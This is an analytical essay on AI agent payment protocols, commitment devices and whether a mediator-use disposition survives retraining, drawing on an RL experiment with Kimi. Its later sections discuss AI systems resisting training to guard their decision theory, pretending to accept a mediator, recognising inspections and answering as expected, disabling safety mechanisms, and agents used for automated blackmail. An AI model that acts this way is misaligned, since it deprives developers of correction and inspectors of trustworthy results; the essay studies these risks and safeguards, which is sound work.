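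AP2 seems to have spread more slowly than MCP. In late July 2026, ten months after the launch, *AP2*, an adoption tracker by the software vendor Lumar, still rated it at "early pilots", though the tracker had no independent measurements. AP2 also has competitors. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) advised merchants in October not to wait for one protocol to win, because probably none will. The same month, Meta, Stripe, Walmart and others were developing another standard for how personal agents deal with businesses, according to PYMNTS's *Meta and Sierra Build Standard for How Personal Agents Interact With Businesses* (2026). McConvey's *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* (2026) reported that the three companies were trying to make their own protocols work together.

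Merchants can cope with several payment protocols by supporting more than one, but competing mediators would be a bigger problem. If Alice sent her demand to one mediator and Bob sent his to another, neither mediator would detect the conflict before both demands took effect, unless the mediators compared demands first.

### How a user authorises a purchase

Suppose a user tells an agent to buy a pair of shoes when the price drops below $100, and then goes offline. AP2 records the user's permission in "mandates", which are cryptographically signed digital documents. The signature shows who approved a document and that nobody has changed it since. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate covers how it may pay. A mandate is "open" while it contains only conditions, and "closed" once it refers to a particular purchase.

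AP2's *Flow Examples* and AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describe the process:

1. **Draft.** The agent drafts two open mandates. One lists the acceptable shoes and shops, and the other sets the budget. Both name the agent's public key, so no other agent can use them.
2. **Approve.** A "trusted surface", a screen that runs on ordinary code with no language model involved, shows the drafts to the user. It confirms the user's identity, for example with a fingerprint, and signs the mandates.
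3. **Find a deal.** When the price drops, the shop signs a description of the order and sends it to the agent.
4. **Close.** The agent fills in two closed mandates for this order and signs them with its own key. Each includes a hash of the shop's signed description, so the agent can't reuse it for a different order.
5. **Get a payment token.** The agent sends the payment mandates to the company that holds the user's card details. This company checks the signatures and the budget, then issues a token for the purchase.
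6. **Check out.** The agent sends the token and the checkout mandates to the shop, which checks that the order matches what the user approved.
7. **Pay.** The shop's payment processor checks that the token belongs to this order. The processor and the shop each issue a signed receipt.

If the user is present at checkout, they approve the final order themselves and the agent doesn't need open mandates.

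The signatures are only as reliable as whoever runs the trusted surface. Under AP2's *Agent Authorization*, the shop can rely either on the organisation that issued the user's digital credential or on the company that provides the agent. Mandates should expire as soon as the task allows; the open mandate in one of the document's examples lasts an hour.

### How far a mandate commits anyone

A buyer who could prove that they were unable to pay more than $100 would have an advantage in bargaining. A mandate with a $100 budget doesn't prove this, because it limits only the agent, and the user can return and sign a new one for $120. The shop can even bring the user back itself, because AP2 lets it ask for direct approval when it can't confirm that an order meets the user's conditions. The shop also doesn't normally see the budget while the price is still being negotiated, because the budget is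 in the payment mandate, which goes to the payment companies.

Nor does an open mandate oblige the agent to buy anything. It only gives the agent permission to buy, within limits.

The shop's signature comes closer to a commitment. According to the full AP2 documentation, a shop signs an order to signal that it will fulfil the order. If it doesn't, the user can present the mandates and receipts as evidence, but AP2 leaves disputes to others to handle. PayPal, which plans to support the protocol, places responsibility on the user, the shop or the card issuer, never on the agent. AP2 therefore depends on people and companies that courts and card networks can already hold to their promises, and it would do little to bind a state or an AI system that nobody could punish.

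One rule does resemble the requirement that agents commit only through the mediator. UCP, a shopping protocol that works with AP2, requires a shop to refuse any order without a mandate during a session in which the shop and the platform both support mandates.

This rule is easy to apply because a payment, unlike a threat, needs the recipient's cooperation. A shop that turns away an order loses a sale, but in the first section's game of Chicken, a driver who ignores a visible commitment to Dare gets −9 instead of 1. Developers could tell their systems to disregard any threat made outside the mediator, but a system that did so would suffer a large loss whenever the threat was real.

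A mediator could still borrow AP2's approach to security. The specification treats a shopping agent as a potential attacker, so ordinary code must do every check. The company that provides the agent must also keep its own signing key out of the agent's reach. A developer could protect the key that signs mediated commitments in the same way, so that the agent couldn't forge a mediated commitment. The agent could still commit by other means, such as through a subagent.

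### Proposals for stronger commitment devices

In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) propose infrastructure that goes further than these protocols. They compare training an AI agent to training a driver, and argue that agents also need an equivalent of traffic lights and roundabouts. This would include identity checks, ways to undo an agent's actions, and commitment devices, which they define as mechanisms that can enforce commitments.

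One of their examples is an assurance contract, in which people pledge money to a project and pay only if enough others do the same. Kickstarter works this way, and agents could use similar contracts to fund projects. Agents could also use conditional commitments like those in the first section to restrain competition, by agreeing to avoid a risky activity as long as others avoid it too. For instance, future agents that run AI companies could promise not to build systems above a certain level of capability without adequate safeguards, if their competitors promise the same.

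Chan and colleagues expect software such as smart contracts to be more useful in the short term than legal or social pressure, because it isn't clear how reliably language models respond to such pressure. But a smart contract about the condition of a building needs a trustworthy source of information about the building. Users may also be able to get around a commitment device. If the device changes an agent's weights so that the agent will take a certain action, the user can shut the agent down.

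They think companies have a commercial reason to build commitment devices, just as companies already sell escrow services. This favours the bargaining module that Torges imagined, but it could also make the original problem worse, because the proposed devices give agents more of the power to commit that the mediator is meant to restrict. A device that holds an agent to a payment might also hold it to a threat. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that some devices could support automated blackmail campaigns. It suggests research on limiting agents' power to commit, and on other ways to build trust, such as identifiers that let an agent build a reputation.

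Commercial demand for commitment devices may also come too late. Chan and colleagues observe that these devices are most useful once agents can negotiate and carry out complex agreements, and that developers could put off building infrastructure for capabilities that are still distant. By the time customers want the devices, some agents may already be able to make credible commitments on their own.

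A protocol that everyone uses is also hard to replace. Chan and colleagues give the example of the Border Gateway Protocol, which directs traffic between the networks that make up the internet but doesn't verify what each network claims about its routes. In 2008, a Pakistani internet provider tried to block YouTube within the country and accidentally took it down worldwide. Networks have still been slow to adopt a version with verification, partly because switching brings little benefit until many others do it too. A mediator with a flawed bargaining rule could last just as long.

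### Official standards in 2026

Governments and industry bodies have concentrated on identity, security and permission. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an initiative on standards for AI agents. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists the initiative's three parts as industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on security and identity. NIST says that innovators may otherwise face a fragmented market and slow adoption.

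EMVCo, which manages technical standards for payment cards, has drafted a framework for purchases by agents. It would let the companies involved in a card payment see what the consumer authorised, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). Andrew Shikiar, head of the FIDO Alliance, wrote in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that agents already negotiate terms for people, but that who is behind an agent's transaction, and how anyone could confirm it, are unresolved questions.

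These descriptions don't mention threats, or agreements that would bind an agent's later behaviour. Some of the work could still help a mediator, which would need to know who had made each demand.

### What a mediator would ask of developers

Companies gained from adopting these protocols and gave up little. When OpenAI supported MCP, its products could use thousands of tools that others had connected, and it could still connect tools in other ways. A mediator for threats would bring no comparable everyday benefit, and each developer could gain by secretly keeping ways to commit without it.

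A common format for demands looks achievable, given that competitors adopted MCP and A2A within about a year and both founding companies were willing to hand control to a neutral body. Developers might not need a new network, because a format for sealed demands could start as an extension of A2A, as AP2 did. Chan and colleagues similarly ask whether a communication protocol could include a way to signal or carry out commitments.

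There is less evidence that developers would let outsiders check what their systems can do. The closest test may be the industry body for testing and auditing AI models that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing in September 2026. According to PYMNTS's *AI Standards Push Can Borrow From the Payments Playbook* (2026), AI developers still disagreed about who should evaluate models and how often. The talks were at an early stage, so the disagreement doesn't mean they will fail. But the same questions would arise with a mediator, and its inspectors would have a harder job because they would be looking for an ability that a developer might want to hide.

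## Whether the disposition would survive retraining and self-modification

Rivals learn about only one version of an AI system from an inspection. Developers retrain and replace their systems often, and advanced systems may learn to change themselves. A disposition to commit only through a mediator would have to survive all these changes, most of which would have nothing to do with the mediator.

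### Three places to put the disposition

Developers could train the disposition into a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds. They could put it in the scaffolding, where code would intercept a threat before it leaves the system. Or they could rely on infrastructure outside the system, such as a server that holds the only key for signing mediated commitments.

| Location | What could remove or bypass the disposition |
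|---|---|
| Weights | Further training, a new model trained from scratch, or changes the system makes to itself |
| Scaffolding | An edit to the code, or a copy of the model running without it |
| Outside infrastructure | Participants leaving, an attack on the operator, or any commitment that doesn't need the key |

A new model trained from scratch inherits nothing from the old model's weights. Developers can reuse the old scaffolding with the new model, but it may not work as well. In the surrogate-goal experiment, for instance, the scaffolding often failed with GPT-3.5 because the model refused to translate the threats.

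Retraining a system doesn't affect the infrastructure outside it, but that infrastructure controls only the commitments that pass through it. A system could still commit on its own, as a driver in a game of chicken does by throwing out the steering wheel. To prevent this, developers would have to rely on safeguards in the system's weights or scaffolding. The same developer usually controls both, so it could remove both sets of safeguards at once.

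### How rewarding good deals could train it away

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and the developer adjusts the weights to make higher-scoring attempts more likely. A developer that trains a model to negotiate might score each attempt by how much the model wins for its own side.

Suppose copies of one model play the first section's game of Chicken against each other. At first they all use the mediator, which gets both players to Swerve, so each scores 3. Then one copy happens to bind itself to Dare before its counterpart acts. The counterpart Swerves, the first copy scores 5, and training makes this behaviour more common.

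Let q be the share of attempts that use the mediator, and assume that a copy using the mediator Swerves when it meets one that has bound itself. The average scores are then:

- using the mediator: 3q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + 2q
- binding itself to Dare: 5q − 9(1 − q) = 14q − 9

Binding scores higher whenever q is above 5/6, so training would weaken the disposition until the copies ignored the mediator in about one attempt in six. They would then score 2.67 on average instead of 3, and one game in 36 would end in a crash.

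The developer could prevent this by making copies that use the mediator sometimes Dare against copies that have bound themselves. If they Dare more than one time in seven, binding always scores worse than using the mediator. But the developer would have to include these encounters in training and accept some crashes, which would lower the scores it is trying to raise.

Training could also select against using the mediator because its main benefit is rare. Suppose using it reduces the value of each ordinary deal by 1%, but once in 10,000 negotiations it prevents a conflict that would destroy as much value as 1,000 deals create. On average, the mediator saves ten times as much value as it loses. But a training run of 1,000 negotiations has about a 90% chance of containing no such conflict, in which case the scores would reflect only the loss.

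### What reinforcement learning did to one model's views

*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* describes a recent experiment on how this kind of training affects a model's reasoning. The researchers trained Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 model on games against copies of itself. Each copy gets 1 point if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 2 and the other loses 1.

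The right choice depends on the player's decision theory, or its rule for judging actions. A player who follows causal decision theory considers only what its action would cause. Its choice doesn't affect its copy's choice, and defecting earns one more point whatever the copy does, so the player defects. A player who follows evidential decision theory also considers what its action is evidence of. If it cooperates, its copy probably will too, so the player may cooperate.

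The researchers wrote 32 versions of the game without words like "prisoner" or "defect". In one, two market stalls choose whether to hold their prices or slash them. At each of 70 training steps, Kimi gave 16 responses to each version, or about 36,000 in all. The researchers scored each response by how many points it would earn on average against the others in its group of 16, then reinforced it according to how far its score was above or below the group's average.

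Suppose 90% of the responses in a large group cooperate. A cooperative response then scores 0.8 on average and a defecting one scores 1.8, while the group's average is 0.9. Because cooperative responses score below the group's average, training makes cooperation less likely, even though the copies would do best if they all cooperated. Kimi's average score fell as it learned to defect.

Kimi's stated views also changed after training. When asked to name the correct decision theory, it was 3.4 times as likely to choose the causal theory as before. Kimi also answered 130 questions from a benchmark on attitudes to decision theory. On 24 of them, it moved from an answer that fits only evidential theory to one that fits only causal theory, and on two it moved the other way.

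Training Kimi on one kind of choice affected how it reasoned about other kinds. This matters for a mediator because a developer might train a model only on everyday price negotiations and still change how it reasons about threats. The post suggests that agents following causal decision theory may be more likely to get into "turf wars" with each other.

The researchers designed the experiment to make the effect easy to observe. They think it very unlikely that companies will train their models on games this close to the prisoner's dilemma, and the pressure towards causal reasoning may be much weaker in more varied training. Developers might also be able to reverse the effect easily by training a model to hold the views they want. The experiment involved no mediator and didn't start with a disposition that anyone had tried to make durable, so it is better evidence of which way such training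 pushes than of how far it would move a deliberately installed disposition.

### Ways to protect it during training

A developer could reward the copies for their joint result. In Chicken, two copies that use the mediator score 6 together. They also score 6 if one binds itself and the other Swerves, but −18 if both bind themselves, so binding never improves their joint score. A reply under the Kimi post suggests that AI companies probably already use joint rewards to train subagents that work together. But rival developers have no obvious reason to reward their systems for each other's success.

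Developers could also penalise a model during later training if its responses to threats change. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a similar penalty, meant to keep a surrogate goal from affecting a model's other behaviour. They couldn't use it in their experiment because OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepted only sample inputs and outputs. A developer training its own model wouldn't have this problem. But if the model reasons at length before each decision, calculating the decision's exact probability would be impractical, and the developer would have to estimate it from samples.

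The Kimi researchers propose an exercise in which one team tries to build more realistic training that pushes a model towards causal decision theory, while another team tests ways to prevent the change. Developers could run the same exercise with a mediator, with one team training a model to win negotiations and the other trying to keep the model using the mediator.

Competition between models might also help. A commenter on the Kimi post points out that training can favour defection within a model while the market favours models whose copies cooperate well, since those models achieve more as a group. Customers might likewise choose systems that rarely end up in damaging standoffs. The commenter asks which effect would be stronger, but the experiment can't show this because it involved training only one model.

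### When leaving the mediator pays

A system that can rewrite itself could remove the disposition without any retraining by its developer. Suppose a mediator can hold both Alice and Bob to an agreement to Swerve, so that staying is worth 3 to Alice. She could instead withdraw from the agreement and rewrite herself so that she always Dares. Her withdrawal would also release Bob. If he Swerves with probability p, Alice's expected payoff is

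5p − 9(1 − p) = 14p − 9,

which is more than 3 when p is above 6/7, or about 86%.

Whether p is that high depends on what Bob knows. If he learns only that Alice has withdrawn, they play ordinary Chicken, where each player Swerves five times in six (about 83%) in the symmetric equilibrium. Alice would then expect a payoff of 2.67 from withdrawing, so she should stay.

If Bob can inspect Alice's new code, he knows that she will Dare. He would get −9 by Daring and 1 by Swerving, so he Swerves, and Alice gets 5. Transparency therefore gives her a reason to leave the mediator. Bob still needs to be able to inspect her, because otherwise she could secretly rewrite herself while the mediator kept him committed to Swerve.

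Bob can discourage Alice from withdrawing by adopting a fixed rule like Yudkowsky's, under which he sometimes Dares against anyone who withdraws. The mediator could also apply such a rule for him. The rule has to make him Dare more than one time in seven, so that p falls below 6/7.

| Bob's situation | Probability that he Swerves | Alice's payoff from leaving |
|---|---|---|
| He knows only that Alice has withdrawn | 5/6 | 2.67 |
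| He sees that she will Dare | 1 | 5 |
| He sees that she will Dare, but his rule makes him Dare one time in five | 4/5 | 2.20 |

If each driver lost 99 in a crash instead of 9, leaving would be worthwhile only if p exceeded about 98%. Bob could then deter Alice with a rule of Daring only one time in 50, if she believed he would follow it. But he would have even more reason to abandon the rule when the time came.

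### Which dispositions an agent would keep

An agent has a continuing reason to keep a disposition that others reward. If counterparts check before every negotiation whether Alice uses the mediator, and offer her a safe deal only if she does, she loses the safe deal each time she fails the check.

Bob's rule against outsiders is harder to keep because it is useful only before Alice decides whether to leave. Once she has left, following the rule gives him −1 on average, while Swerving would give him 1. If the rule's random draw has already come up Dare, he can gain 10 by rewriting himself to ignore it.

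Bob might still follow the rule to deter others. If he backs down and later counterparts find out, each of them may leave the mediator too, and he would get 1 from each encounter instead of 3. Five such encounters would cancel out the 10 he saved. But there may be no later encounters if the dispute is over control of the future.

An AI system's decision theory also affects whether the disposition would survive self-modification. According to *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), an agent that follows causal decision theory should, if it can, rewrite itself to stop using that theory in future dilemmas, but keep using it in any that are already under way. In an example from *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), an agent that rewrites itself before somebody copies it changes the copy too.

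In the prisoner's dilemma from the Kimi experiment, a causal agent would make itself cooperative before being copied, because its copy would then cooperate too. After the copying, it could change only itself, so it would defect. By the same reasoning, it would adopt the mediator disposition to influence counterparts that have not yet inspected it, but would have no reason to do so for a counterpart that had already inspected an older version and settled its plans.

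*Functional Decision Theory* argues instead that an agent should choose as if it were deciding what every copy or accurate prediction of itself will do. If Alice's decision to leave depended on predicting Bob, such an agent in Bob's position might follow his rule even after she had left, because agents that predictably follow such rules face fewer outsiders. The rule is therefore more likely to survive under some decision theories than others, and the Kimi experiment suggests that training can change which theory a model favours.

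### Why better reasoning may not restore it

Cooper and colleagues hold that attitudes to decision theory don't correct themselves. DiGiovanni cites their work against the expectation that more capable systems will notice and correct bad reasoning about commitments.

One reason to take the claim seriously is that an agent has to judge any change by the theory it already holds. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, a causal agent that can rewrite itself freely becomes one that always does what would have looked best by causal reasoning at the moment of the change. This fixes its future dilemmas, but its new theory still isn't ideal. If somebody had already copied the agent or predicted its behaviour before the change, it would permanently keep the mistaken view that it can't influence that copy or prediction.

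According to the Kimi post, stronger models have so far been less sympathetic to causal decision theory, and Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each chose functional decision theory in all 100 samples. This trend doesn't necessarily contradict the claim above, because it could have arisen without the models reasoning their way out of a mistake. Someone who helped develop the benchmark takes it as evidence that AI companies aren't yet doing much of the multi-agent training that would push models toward causal decision theory. Another commenter suspects that the models are telling users what they expect to hear, since people who ask about an obscure theory are often fans of it.

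A system might also resist correction. The forum post *decision theory guarding is sufficient for scheming* considers an AI system whose goals extend beyond its current training. If the system expects training to give it a decision theory it thinks would serve those goals badly, it has a reason to resist the training and keep its current theory. A reply points out that causal agents often want to change how their future selves decide, but the argument requires only that the system dislike the particular change training would make.

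The same could happen with a mediator. A system that valued the disposition might protect it from careless retraining, while one that saw the mediator as a handicap might pretend to accept it. According to the post, systems will probably start guarding their decision theory later in training than their goals, because the reasoning is more elaborate, but will be more likely to succeed if they do. Developers would therefore have a better chance of installing the disposition early, but they might also have more trouble removing it later if it turned out to be a mistake.

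Older evidence suggested that instability could be a problem as well. In *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024) studied reflective stability, which is whether an AI system that could disable a safety mechanism would leave it in place. They proposed two warning signs, a tendency to step back from a task and reconsider priorities, and unstable preferences. In their early tests on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models, the more capable models had less stable preferences. Those models are now far out of date, and the tests concerned preferences in general. A system with steady preferences might still drop a mediator because it calculated that it should.

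### The conflict between credibility and correction

Developers normally want to be able to correct a model if they discover a mistake in its training. But if Bob's developer can switch off his rule against outsiders, Alice can bind herself to Dare and count on the developer to switch it off, because the developer would rather get 1 than risk −9. A disposition that the developer can remove at any moment therefore doesn't deter outsiders. It also doesn't reassure the mediator's other members, who have to worry that the developer will remove it just before an important dispute.

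A permanent disposition would be more credible but would also preserve any mistakes, such as the flaw that Finnveden found in the renegotiation algorithm.

Training a model to resist changes to its disposition would also conflict with other safety work. The post on decision-theory guarding describes the main current plan as making early advanced systems corrigible, meaning willing to accept correction from their developers. A model that learned to protect one disposition from its developer might learn to protect others too. If developers want to make changes difficult, it would be safer to put the obstacle outside the model, for example by requiring several organisations to approve a new version before it can use the mediator.

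The obstacle to changing the disposition only needs to apply during disputes, when the disposition has to be credible. Developers could agree to change it only between disputes and to announce each change, say, 30 days in advance. The notice period would have to be longer than rivals need to check the new version and respond. Otherwise, a developer could remove the disposition and lock in a demand before they could react. But a rival could start a dispute to block a change it disliked, and developers couldn't fix a mistake discovered during a dispute until the dispute ended.

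Developers could also require every participant to agree to a change. This would stop any one participant from quietly giving itself an advantage, but it would also let a participant that benefited from a mistake veto the correction. An independent panel could overrule such a veto if the participants trusted it, though they would then have to worry about who controlled the panel.

The most promising compromise may be to make the disposition to use a mediator hard to remove but leave the mediator's rules open to revision. Counterparts mainly need to know that a system won't bind itself elsewhere, so the first formula for choosing a fallback doesn't have to last forever. The compromise would still need an exception in case a war destroyed the mediator. It would also leave participants dependent on whoever could revise the rules, so a captured mediator could do a lot of damage before they could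 leave.

Early versions should probably be easy to correct, even if that makes their commitments less credible. The bargaining theory still has known gaps, and developers have little evidence about how long a disposition like this would last. In low-stakes negotiations, developers could accept losing some deals because a counterpart doubted the AI's commitment. They could make the disposition harder to remove as they gained experience, although the race to commit might not leave them much time.

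### Checking each new version

Counterparts could start by asking for a hash of the system's weights and code. If the hash matches the one from the last inspection, and secure hardware confirms that this version is running, they know that the weights and code haven't changed. Any update produces a different hash, though, and the hash doesn't show what the update did. Inspectors can read changes to the scaffolding line by line, but training can alter billions of weights at once, and nobody can read a disposition directly from the new weights.

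Inspectors would therefore also have to test how the new version behaves. If they gave it 3,000 varied opportunities to commit outside the mediator and it took none of them, they could be about 95% confident that it would take fewer than one in 1,000 such opportunities. That level of confidence may be enough for small trades but not for a threat of war. The calculation assumes that the tests resemble the situations the system will face.

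The Kimi experiment shows how much the wording of a test can matter. Before training, Kimi never said that cooperating with a copy of itself in the prisoner's dilemma was irrational. After training, it said so in 18 of 20 samples. But when the researchers asked whether LessWrong, a forum whose users mostly favour cooperation in this game, recommends irrational behaviour in the game, Kimi answered "no" in all 20 samples both before and after training. An inspector who had asked only about the forum would have missed the change.

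A model that was trying to protect its decision theory might also recognise an inspection and give the expected answers. Inspectors could disguise the tests as ordinary work and check the training data and reward rules for anything that favoured commitments made outside the mediator. For example, if the developer had scored a model only on the deals it won, inspectors could test that version more thoroughly.

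They would also have to look beyond explicit commitments. DiGiovanni notes an argument that agents with an updateless decision theory, which *Boomerang* also discusses, may not need commitments in the usual sense, because they already follow the policy they would have chosen in advance. He treats adopting such a theory as a commitment. A system could therefore become able to make credible threats by adopting one, without signing anything, deploying a subagent or breaking an explicit rule about the mediator.

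Rivals may not want to open their systems to each other after every update. A neutral inspector could test each new version and report only whether it passed. The mediator could then issue a signing key to the approved version and cancel the previous version's key. During an inspection, the developer could keep the previous version running for important negotiations, so it could still make mediated commitments.

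Some doubt would remain, but counterparts might accept compensation for it. DiGiovanni suggests responding slightly more readily to surrogate threats, partly to compensate a threatener who may doubt that the surrogate goal is real. In Chicken, suppose Bob thinks there is a 10% chance that Alice's latest update has removed her disposition, which would leave him with 1 instead of 3. His expected payoff from staying falls to 2.8, so a payment of 0.2 from Alice would make up the difference. The payment wouldn't prove that she was honest, though, because if she planned to Dare, she would expect to gain an extra 2, which would more than cover it.

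Inspections would be hardest if a system could modify itself continually, since it might change again before inspectors had finished. Such a system could send a fixed subagent to negotiate, with weights and code that nobody could alter until the dispute was over. Inspectors would then have to check the subagent only once. But the larger system could still change, so they would also need to make sure it couldn't replace the subagent or make a threat by some other route.
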